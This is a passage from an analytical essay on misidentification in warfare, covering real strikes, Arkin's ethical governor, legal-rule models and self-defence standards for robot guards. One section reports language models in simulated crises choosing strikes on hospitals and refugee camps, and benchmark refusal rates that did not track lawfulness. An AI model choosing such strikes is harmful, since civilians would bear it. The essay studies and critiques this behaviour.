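The investigators were harder on this captain than Fogarty had been on the earlier one. They judged his decision against all the information available to him, not just what his crew had told him, and found it neither responsible nor prudent. But they also blamed weak training and poor teamwork. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A naval officer told TWZ that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet.

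Much less is known about a larger friendly-fire case in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E jets over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. Unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). When Air Data News covered the case, neither government had publicly confirmed which aircraft or weapon was responsible.

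*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying into Kuwait. They had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The case can't be attributed to either people or equipment without a published account of what the Kuwaiti operators or pilots saw and whether the American jets sent a friendly reply.

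### Lavender and the twenty-second check

People on the ground carry no transponders, and soldiers misidentified them long before anyone used AI to choose targets. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The operators had followed a white car for hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an aid organisation and had been loading water containers. An Air Force review blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, which hours of watching did not correct.

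Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case in which software reportedly marked people as targets. The main account is an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. By their account, the army authorised wide use of the lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

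Formosa Deportiva reprints one officer's statement that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Officers told Abraham that the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters.

The army disputes this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India's summary, the army says that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and commanders decide whether to strike. The opinion article in Formosa Deportiva claims that the military conceded the 10% error figure, but in Abraham's investigation the figure comes from the unnamed officers. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, similarly attributes an admission of poor vetting to the Israeli military,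 and links to Abraham's article. Both sides agree that a system called Lavender exists, but the claims about its error rate and the time officers spent on each name rest on the officers' testimony.

If the testimony is right, the 10% is a share of the people on the list, like the 72% who were civilians in the town square, and not a share of all innocent people. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so the system would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of those who didn't belong to an armed group. That is impressive accuracy by the usual standards for classifiers, but it would still have put 3,700 people on a list for killing. The 10% found in the sample may not have held for the rest of the list.

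The real error may also have been larger, because the check was apparently for membership in the group, not for the lasting combat role that the ICRC's test requires. One of Abraham's sources said that the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. A system trained this way could mark civilians for attack even when it worked as its trainers intended.

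A check that a target is male could remove any women from the list, but it would leave nearly all the wrongly marked men. For the review to work like the guard's independent second look, the officer would need new evidence, such as a recent conversation or an informant's report, and more than 20 seconds to consider it. Intelligence officers in wartime are often tired, stressed and in a hurry, and Laurent Gisel, who heads an ICRC legal team, told Gault that people tend to trust such systems, especially under those conditions.

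One Israeli soldier defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, so this is a reasonable argument for using some kind of machine. It's a weaker defence of Lavender, because people in the same army, in the same weeks, decided how much evidence was enough and how closely to check the results. The officers also described how many bystander deaths the army would accept per target, but that concerns the value of lives, not the accuracy of identification.

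### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

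The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had new entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst reportedly noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

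American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date information, though the officials couldn't explain why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

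On this account, people gave Maven a record that was years out of date, and Maven passed it on quickly. Maven did not itself mistake the school for a barracks. Analysts, lawyers and commanders normally review a target in turn, but if they all start from the same database entry, their approvals are not independent checks. Civilian-protection staff might have added something new, but the Pentagon had cut most of them, leaving one of ten at CENTCOM, and none of them reviewed the site. The officials weren't sure that a review would have caught the mistake.

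Speed probably made the problem worse. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if reviewers had caught 99 of every 100 bad entries, a large enough batch could still have included one they missed.

Several parts of the account remain unproven. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports, citing sources, that in October 2026 the Pentagon was planning to hold its report back until after the November elections at the earliest. When the Los Angeles Times article appeared in September, the United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility, although UN investigators had attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that planners used pictures about seven years old which didn't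 show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown the painted walls and the pitch, so the planners may have used older images or missed what was in them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In Minab, people ordered the strike on a particular building. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have chosen its final target itself. According to a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software was supposed to select a target, probably propane tanks.

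Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for remote control. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia computers inside drones of this type. They said one held unencrypted pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

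Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a preprogrammed route. That could also explain the radio silence. The code for recognising propane tanks is much stronger evidence, because a drone flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates would not need it.

Even so, the public evidence mostly concerns other drones. The reporters saw two that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. The assessment comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. There is good evidence that Russia was using drones able to select targets. This one probably did so on 6 July, but that is harder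 for an outsider to check.

It's also unclear whether the software misidentified anything. The drone hit the wall of a building beside the petrol station, not the tanks, and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. If the investigators are right, its program was designed to detect a kind of object and didn't need to identify the people nearby. Detecting propane tanks perfectly would not have made the drone any less dangerous to the student. The people who launched it made the most important decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city.

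### Why the incidents don't give an error rate

Experiments can measure error rates directly because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones, and gave them less than a second to decide whether to shoot. Under the tightest time limit, the volunteers were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black, a difference that a single average error rate would have hidden. The volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life was at risk, so the figures don't apply directly to a battlefield.

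A useful test of a machine that tells armed from unarmed people would need separate error counts for each group, as the town square example shows. It should include people holding shovels and crutches, seen at night and from the angles a drone would have. A test of recognising surrender would need to include wounded people who can raise only one arm. It would also need video as well as still pictures, because someone may drop a weapon between one frame and the next.

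Counting incidents gives only the number of known mistakes. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of correct identifications, which no army publishes. If two systems each cause three wrongful attacks in a year, but one makes 100 identifications and the other 100,000, their error rates are 3% and 0.003%. The Defense Science Board's figures for Patriot come closer than most to giving an error rate, but they don't show how many of the 41,000 flights a Patriot radar tracked.

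The number of known mistakes is probably too low as well, especially for some victims. Air forces and airlines notice when one of their aircraft goes missing. But if a sentry robot shoots a farmer at night and its log records him as a fighter, the shooting counts as a correct identification until a relative or a journalist shows otherwise. This is one reason the best-documented cases involve aircraft.

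So the list of incidents can't show whether machines make fewer mistakes than people. In most of these cases it would be hard to decide whether to attribute the mistake to a person or a machine, because people acted on what a machine showed them, or a machine worked from what people had given it. To measure the difference, an army would have to record every identification, including those after which it didn't fire, and let someone outside the unit check a random sample against what was later learned about the people involved.

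## How rules for lethal force can be written into a machine

Even if the sentry's classifier never makes a mistake, the robot still needs a permission check that turns "enemy soldier, armed, forty metres away" into a decision to fire or hold fire. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ mainly in how much of the law of war the machine must apply by itself.

### Arkin's ethical governor

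Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the name "governor" from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes lethal force, the governor allows it, changes how the robot attacks, or blocks it. The governor doesn't look for targets. In 2009 his laboratory demonstrated a prototype on a simulated drone.

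Before the governor considers any attack, people must have authorised lethal force and someone must have accepted responsibility for it. Each proposal then goes through six steps:

1. The control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It works these out again for every new proposal.
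3. It checks how certain the identification is. The perception software attaches a certainty to each label, and people set the required minimum before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot holds fire and can try to get a better look.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It checks the obligations. If none of them requires lethal force, it blocks the attack.
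6. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the collateral damage acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Some prohibitions come from the law of war, and nobody can change those without two-key permission. The other prohibitions and all the obligations come from the rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when force is allowed on a particular mission. Every rule has a logical formula for the machine and a plain English description, so the governor can report which rule stopped an attack.

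Step 5 makes the governor stricter than the law, which lets a soldier attack a lawful target but seldom requires it. The Afghan girl who was scouting for the Taliban would be safe from this robot unless its orders required it to attack lookouts. But if a commander writes a broad obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", step 5 stops few attacks on convoys.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

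In one simulated mission, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where its orders allow attacks. A hospital is just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack, as it does whenever it identifies enemy forces.

No prohibition protects the convoy itself, and the order to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack it. The governor then begins its search with the most effective weapon, the bomb. In the researchers' invented figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire. For each release position that would destroy the target, the governor checks the prohibitions again and estimates the "carnage", which includes deaths and damage to buildings. It keeps the permitted position with the least carnage.

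The acceptable level of collateral damage depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies none, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If a bomb would cause too much collateral damage even in the best position, the governor considers the next weapon. If every available weapon would cause too much, it calls off the attack.

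This convoy is at level 2. Some positions would damage the hospital, which the law prohibits. Others would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than a level 2 target justifies. The governor finds a position that spares both buildings and approves the bomb, although it may kill the people in the taxi.

A person set the level at 2. At level 3, the governor might have accepted some of the positions that damage the apartment building. The choice of what to measure also matters. In the prototype, the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but can kill non-combatants within 2,000 feet, so a strike that leaves a building undamaged can still kill people outside it.

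The search is also flawed because it stops at the first weapon that causes an acceptable amount of harm, even if a weaker weapon would cause less. That is defensible in this mission, where the alternative to the bomb is a missile that fails four times out of five. But the governor would still not evaluate the second weapon if it had an 85% chance of success and endangered half as many people. The legal duty to choose weapons that spare civilians could well require using it in that case.

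In another test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Most people would probably hold fire because of the mourners, but that prohibition would not have applied to a funeral in an open field.

### Separate tests for separate legal duties

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, started from the procedure that NATO commanders follow when they choose targets. Their design has two parts. The first, which can use machine learning, lists the available attacks, predicts their results and estimates how good or bad those results would be. The second applies the legal tests. Zurek and colleagues want this part to consist of explicit rules so that people can find out afterwards why an attack passed.

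In this model, an "attack" is a combination of a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. The model first removes every attack aimed directly at people or things that the law protects. Zurek and colleagues assume that this filter works, but acknowledge that recognising direct participation in hostilities is much harder than telling military aircraft from civilian ones.

For each remaining attack, the model predicts the possible results and weights them by their probability. On the simplest scale, a one-in-ten chance of killing 20 civilians counts as two expected deaths. The attack must then pass five tests:

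1. No other attack offers the same military advantage with less harm to civilians.
2. The harm is not excessive for the advantage (proportionality).
3. No other attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm (minimisation).
4. The attack achieves what the commander wants.
5. It doesn't use a weapon in a way that a treaty forbids.

If several attacks pass, the model ranks them by military advantage.

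The same three researchers wrote the proportionality rule more clearly in an earlier paper. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, treat an attack as lawful if

expected civilian harm / expected military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the highest ratio that is not excessive. To use invented numbers, suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition store, sets *p* at 0.5, and requires an advantage of at least 8.

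| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Ratio | Least harm for equal advantage | Proportionality | Minimisation | Commander's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Large bomb at night | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Small bomb at night | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The large bomb at night looks like the right choice, but it fails the minimisation test because the small bomb has a better ratio, even though the small bomb wouldn't do the job. No attack passes every test, so the machine holds fire. This happens because the tests run in parallel, so the minimisation test compares an attack with all the others, including those that another test rules out. A programmer could fix this by checking the commander's goal first. Here the mistake spares civilians, but if the target were a rocket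 launcher aimed at a town, holding fire could lead to deaths.

The proportionality formula in the 2023 paper seems to be reversed. It permits an attack if the military advantage is no greater than *p* times a score that rises as civilian harm falls. An attack could therefore become impermissible if its advantage increased while the harm stayed the same, the opposite of the rule Zurek and colleagues describe in words. Readers can spot a mistake like this because the rule is written out, but it would be much harder to find in a neural network.

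Kwik and colleagues call their design deliberately optimistic because it gives the machine all of the commander's legal tests. An army could give the machine fewer tests, or it could use the weapon only where there are no civilians, such as in some parts of the sea, and skip the tests that weigh civilian harm.

### A weapon that only refuses

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a much more modest machine. They call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of a "maximally just" system, which must determine which attacks are permitted and which are required. Their own "minimally just" weapon leaves the choice of target to people and blocks only attacks that are plainly forbidden. For example, a missile would turn away if its camera detected a red cross on the target's roof or people there clearly surrendering.

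This design avoids most of the hard questions because it needs no importance scale, no *p*, and no definition of a lawful target. If it misses a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile. If it detects one that isn't there, it spares a target someone wanted to destroy, which is usually the less serious mistake.

Enemies could paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. This is unlawful, and armies already face the problem with human pilots, but a machine that always turns away from the symbol is easier to exploit than a pilot who can ask for a second opinion.

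A bigger limitation is that most civilians don't carry a protective symbol. The missile would not have spared the farmer with the rifle, and it would have spared the school in Minab only if its designers had built it to recognise schools. The benefit also depends on people checking their targets as carefully as before. If officers rely on the missile to catch their mistakes, it could kill more civilians than the missile it replaced.

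### Language models in simulated wars

Nobody has to write out the law of war for a language model, because its training text probably includes the Geneva Conventions and much commentary on them. Armed forces are already interested in these models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts for language models that draft plans and suggest courses of action.

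He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulated crises each. In every simulation, copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

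All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, respectively, but only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable. The region of the crisis made no clear difference to these strikes.

Drinkall also assigned each strike on a civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three real attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models' strikes became more harmful as the crises went on.

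Despite these breach rates, the models chose civilian targets far less often than they would have at random. If each country used all its choices, a simulation contained 252 actions, and random choice would have produced 42 strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged fewer than four. Still, an army would not accept a planning officer who occasionally proposed bombing a refugee camp.

The list named each target, so poor cameras can't explain the models' choices. A simple permission check could have prevented these choices by deleting five items from the list. This is a good reason to constrain a language model with written rules, although real targets aren't labeled so clearly.

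Drinkall acknowledges that a list on which half the actions are strikes may encourage attacks, and that his casualty figures are rough. He also notes that he had no human players for comparison, so the results don't establish whether officers would have done better. The models played governments in a war game, which is a different task from advising on a particular strike.

Earlier in 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and tested whether the models refused. Drinkall argues that refusals are useful but insufficient evidence, because a model that rejects a flagrantly illegal order may still choose harmful actions when nobody has pointed out the problem.

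A larger test, *WARBENCH*, followed in March 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and people, and asked nine models what to do. Military lawyers turned the law into checklists. The proportionality checklist, for example, compared the expected advantage with the expected harm, using earlier cases as a guide. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints its recommendations met.

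| Model | Compliance score | Scenarios refused | Legal constraints mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
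| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also respected more of them, which suggests that many violations happened because the model overlooked a rule. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The large commercial models mostly got difficult proportionality questions wrong, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

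Only the three models at the bottom of the table are small enough to run on a robot without a network connection. On a gaming laptop they took about half a minute per decision, far too long for the sentry. Engineers can fit a model on weaker hardware by storing its numbers less precisely, but the strongest compression lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 31.0% to 7.5%.

Refusals were a poor guide to lawfulness. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored lower. All the commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar.

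Asking models to reason before answering helped a little, adding 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five models that could do it. Li and colleagues suggest that an army could tell a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. That takes little effort and is worth doing, but it wouldn't make the small models safe to use.

If a mission involves ten legal constraints and a model has an independent 92% chance of respecting each one, it will respect all ten only 43% of the time.

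The scoring also has weaknesses. The judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were three of the nine language models being tested. Li and colleagues checked possible judges against human experts on 27 scenarios, and the three they used agreed with the experts on 23 to 25 when given the lawyers' checklists. A majority vote should remove some of the remaining errors, but the gap between the top two models is too small to rely on. The much larger gap between the big and small models is more convincing. Like Drinkall, the researchers compared models only with each other, and models released since early 2026 may score differently.

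### Rules inherit the errors of perception

The ethical governor applies its rules to labels, so any mistake in the labels carries over into its decisions. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that sensors will improve and that a robot can wait when it is unsure because it doesn't need to protect itself. He expects that such machines could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, but he lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

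A robot on its own can wait, but it must be able to detect when its classification is uncertain. The governor's minimum certainty is useful only if about 95% of the people whom the classifier labels "combatant, 95% certain" are combatants. A classifier can meet this standard in a test with equal numbers of combatants and noncombatants but fail it badly in a village with hardly any fighters, because the base rate of combatants is much lower there.

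Missing information can also keep a prohibition from applying, because the prototype's governor applies one only when it has evidence that triggers it. If a hospital is missing from the map and the cameras don't recognise it, the governor has no evidence that the target is near a hospital, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Designers could reverse this by requiring recent positive evidence that a building is in military use before the robot fires. The robot would then hold fire on more lawful targets, but a hospital's absence from an out-of-date map would no longer allow it to fire.

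### Harm and advantage have no common unit

To calculate a ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, a machine needs a number for each. Deaths can be counted, but it is much less clear how many deaths equal the destruction of a bridge, and the answer may soon change if the enemy has already crossed it. Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty in their model is valuing the results of an attack, which is harder than comparing those values. Everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but Zurek and colleagues note that reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to bomb a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting.

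They suggest two ways to get the numbers. Experts could write a formula based on the weapon and the people and buildings nearby, or people could score many possible results and a machine could learn from their scores. Either way, the values come from human judgement. The law doesn't set a value for *p*. The legal test is what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the circumstances, and two reasonable attackers may decide differently.

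Defenders of coding these rules can answer that commanders already make these comparisons without a common unit, and often without being able to explain them. Writing down a number at least lets other people see it and object. This is a fair point, because a written scale can be examined in a way that a commander's instincts cannot. If the importance scale in Arkin's prototype were an army's real policy, a lawyer could ask why levels 3 and 4 allow exactly the same harm, or why level 5 has no upper limit.

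Armies already use thresholds for expected civilian deaths to determine who must approve an attack, but these don't settle whether the attack is proportionate. According to Drinkall, an American strike in Iraq in 2003 needed approval from the Secretary of Defence or the president if planners expected it to kill 30 civilians. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure for urban strikes was 35.

A machine could use numbers in the same way. It could reject an attack that would kill a hundred civilians to destroy one truck, approve one that endangers no civilians, and send everything in between to a person. It could recognise the extreme cases without an exact figure for how many lives a target is worth. This would work for a planned strike, when there are hours to decide. A robot sentry with ten seconds to decide can't refer the decision to a person, so its designers should probably have it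 hold fire in the middle cases unless someone's life is in immediate danger.

### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that supplying the missing numbers would not solve the problem. Their first argument starts from the claim that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. However carefully people write the list, a case will eventually arise in which following it is plainly wrong, and a person with good judgement will see this without needing another rule. A machine can only follow its program, so it will make moral mistakes that such a person would not.

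The simulated funeral illustrates this argument. A programmer could add a rule against attacking funerals, but someone would then have to decide whether it covers a wake, or a commander who holds planning meetings at gravesides because he knows about the rule.

One reply is that a permission check only has to keep the robot within the law, not reproduce all of moral judgement, and the law of war is already a set of written rules. This argument works for the ban on attacking prisoners, but less well for the rules on "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, because lawmakers chose those words to leave room for judgement.

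Machine learning offers another reply. A language model learns from examples instead of following moral rules that somebody wrote, so it may respond sensibly to a funeral in a field without a rule about funerals. It still runs on a program, but even if people can't write down good judgement, a machine might still learn it. The argument is therefore much stronger against Arkin's governor than against a learned system. But an army that chooses the learned system gives up much of the predictability that made written rules attractive, and the WARBENCH scores don't suggest that it would get reliable judgement in return.

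Purves, Jenkins and Strawser themselves don't think this argument settles the matter. Even if a machine makes more moral mistakes than a soldier, it might make so few mistakes of fact and aim that it kills fewer innocent people overall. Whether it does is an empirical question.

The argument gives designers a good reason to be careful about what the robot does when no rule fits. If the robot may shoot whenever no prohibition applies, any exception the programmers forgot can get someone killed. If it may shoot only in a few narrowly described situations, a forgotten exception will more often make it hold fire. Arkin's requirement of an obligation to shoot allows this safer design if commanders write the obligations narrowly.

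### What no program can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make a stronger claim in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They describe a kind of situation in which one of two choices is clearly right and the machine has all the relevant information, and argue, with a mathematical proof, that no program can make the right choice in every such case.

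In their military version, computers drive all the cars, and terrorists have tampered with some of the software so that whole convoys crash. Drones land on suspicious vehicles and read the autopilot's code. A drone must use deadly force if the code is malicious and must not if it is harmless.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no program can answer it correctly in every case. The argument is short:

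1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker that always answers correctly.
2. Use it to build another program, Contrary. When Contrary receives a program's code, it asks Checker whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, it stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own code. If it stops, Checker must have said that it would run for ever. If it runs for ever, Checker must have said that it would stop.
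4. Either way Checker was wrong, so no such program can exist.

Englert and colleagues then connect this to the drones by writing an autopilot around an arbitrary program. When the autopilot receives a signal *n* characters long, it runs the program for *n* steps. If the program stops within those steps, the autopilot crashes the convoy. Otherwise it drives on normally. Some signal will therefore make the autopilot crash the convoy if and only if the program eventually stops. A drone that could always recognise a malicious autopilot could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

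The proof is sound, but it has very little bearing on the sentry at the depot gate. It concerns a machine that must judge any software anyone could write, for every possible input. The sentry has to tell a rifle from a shovel, which is hard because of bad light and poor training data. Englert and colleagues accept that the undecidable cases might be rare and artificial. They also make no claim about whether a human inspector would do better, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a soldier.

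People can still check an ethical governor's rules. The prototype's rules combine statements that are either true or false. With 20 statements there are about a million combinations, and an ordinary computer could go through all of them to confirm that the governor never approves an attack on someone marked as a prisoner. This would rule out one source of error, though it wouldn't show that the classifier marks prisoners correctly.

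For more complicated software, Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof, which a computer can check, that the program does what it should. This avoids the halting problem because the inspector only has to check a proof, not find one for every possible program. Some harmless programs would fail the inspection because nobody had managed to prove them safe. Rejecting a harmless program is acceptable if the result is that the army doesn't buy the robot, but not if the result is that a drone shoots the driver.

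They also worried that a government could use their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem shows that any such program must fail in some cases, but not that a particular killing was one of them. Nobody has to arm a machine and make its use of force depend on a question it can't always answer.

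## When a robot may use force to protect someone

Suppose the war has ended, the same robot still guards the depot, and a former enemy soldier walks up to the gate. A week earlier the robot could lawfully have shot him while he slept, but now it may use force only if he is about to hurt somebody. If the depot's own cook runs at a human guard with a kitchen knife, the robot may use force against the cook too.

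Protective force stops an attack on someone, so whether it is justified depends on what a person is about to do, not on whose side they are on. The permission check therefore requires a good prediction of the next few seconds and no longer requires identifying which army a person belongs to.

### Imminence, necessity and proportion

*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), an article on criminal law, gives the usual legal test. People may use force that would otherwise be a crime if they reasonably believe they need it against an imminent and unlawful attack. Much the same test covers defending someone else. It contains three conditions:

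- *Imminence.* The attack has started or is just about to. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council that this means "a matter of seconds, not hours".
- *Necessity.* Nothing less harmful would stop the attack. If the guard can simply lock the gate, he may not shoot.
- *Proportionate response.* The harm done must not be excessive compared with the harm prevented.

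The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates the last condition with a woman who is about to slap another for spilling tomato juice on her carpet. The victim's only defence is a flamethrower, so using it is necessary to prevent the slap, but it would still be plainly wrong. Harm to the attacker counts here, unlike in the law of war, but harm to bystanders is much harder to justify. It seems permissible to kill several members of a gang to save the one person they are trying to murder, but not to kill one bystander unless that saves considerably more people.

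*Self-Defense Without Imminence* argues for dropping the first condition. If force is the only way to prevent an attack, there seems to be no reason to make the victim wait until the attack is about to begin. For example, if a kidnapper will kill his captive tomorrow and she can overpower him only while he sleeps tonight, she has a good case for doing so.

Even if this is right about people, designers should keep the condition for robots. The captive knows what is coming, but a machine that predicted tomorrow's murders would mostly accuse innocent people, because murderers are so rare. Seeing a man swing an axe at someone is much better evidence of a threat than such a prediction.

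Whether killing an attacker is necessary also depends on how likely less harmful force is to work. If killing him has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, most people would call the killing necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance instead, they might not. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk the victim should bear for the attacker's sake.

### The police standard

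The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) apply these conditions to the police. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use firearms against people only when someone faces death, serious injury or a similarly grave danger, and only when less extreme means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Before firing, they must identify themselves and give the person a warning and time to respond, unless this would be pointless or would put someone in serious danger. Afterwards, they must get medical help for anyone they have hurt.

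The principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding. Heyns summarised the central one as the "protect life" principle, under which the police may intentionally take a life only to save another. They may not kill to protect property, so they may not kill a thief to stop him escaping with the depot's fuel. In peacetime, then, the robot may threaten lethal force to protect the guard but not the fuel.

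Under the principles, governments should also prepare for incidents by giving officers a range of weapons, including non-lethal ones, and equipment such as shields and armoured vehicles that reduces the need for weapons. Heyns stressed that the state has to provide such equipment, not just use it when it happens to be available.

Moral philosophers reach a similar conclusion about individuals. If a man expects an attack and deliberately leaves his Taser at home, he can't easily claim that he had to use his gun. A police force that buys a robot armed only with a rifle couldn't easily claim that the robot had to shoot.

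### A defender with no life to lose

Human guards may sometimes shoot early because waiting could cost them their own lives. A robot doesn't have this reason, as Arkin argues about robots in war. The argument for holding it to a stricter standard runs as follows:

1. Lethal force is permissible only when no less harmful means would protect a person.
2. People need not choose a less harmful means if it would expose them to serious injury or death.
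3. Damage to a robot is not an injury or a death.
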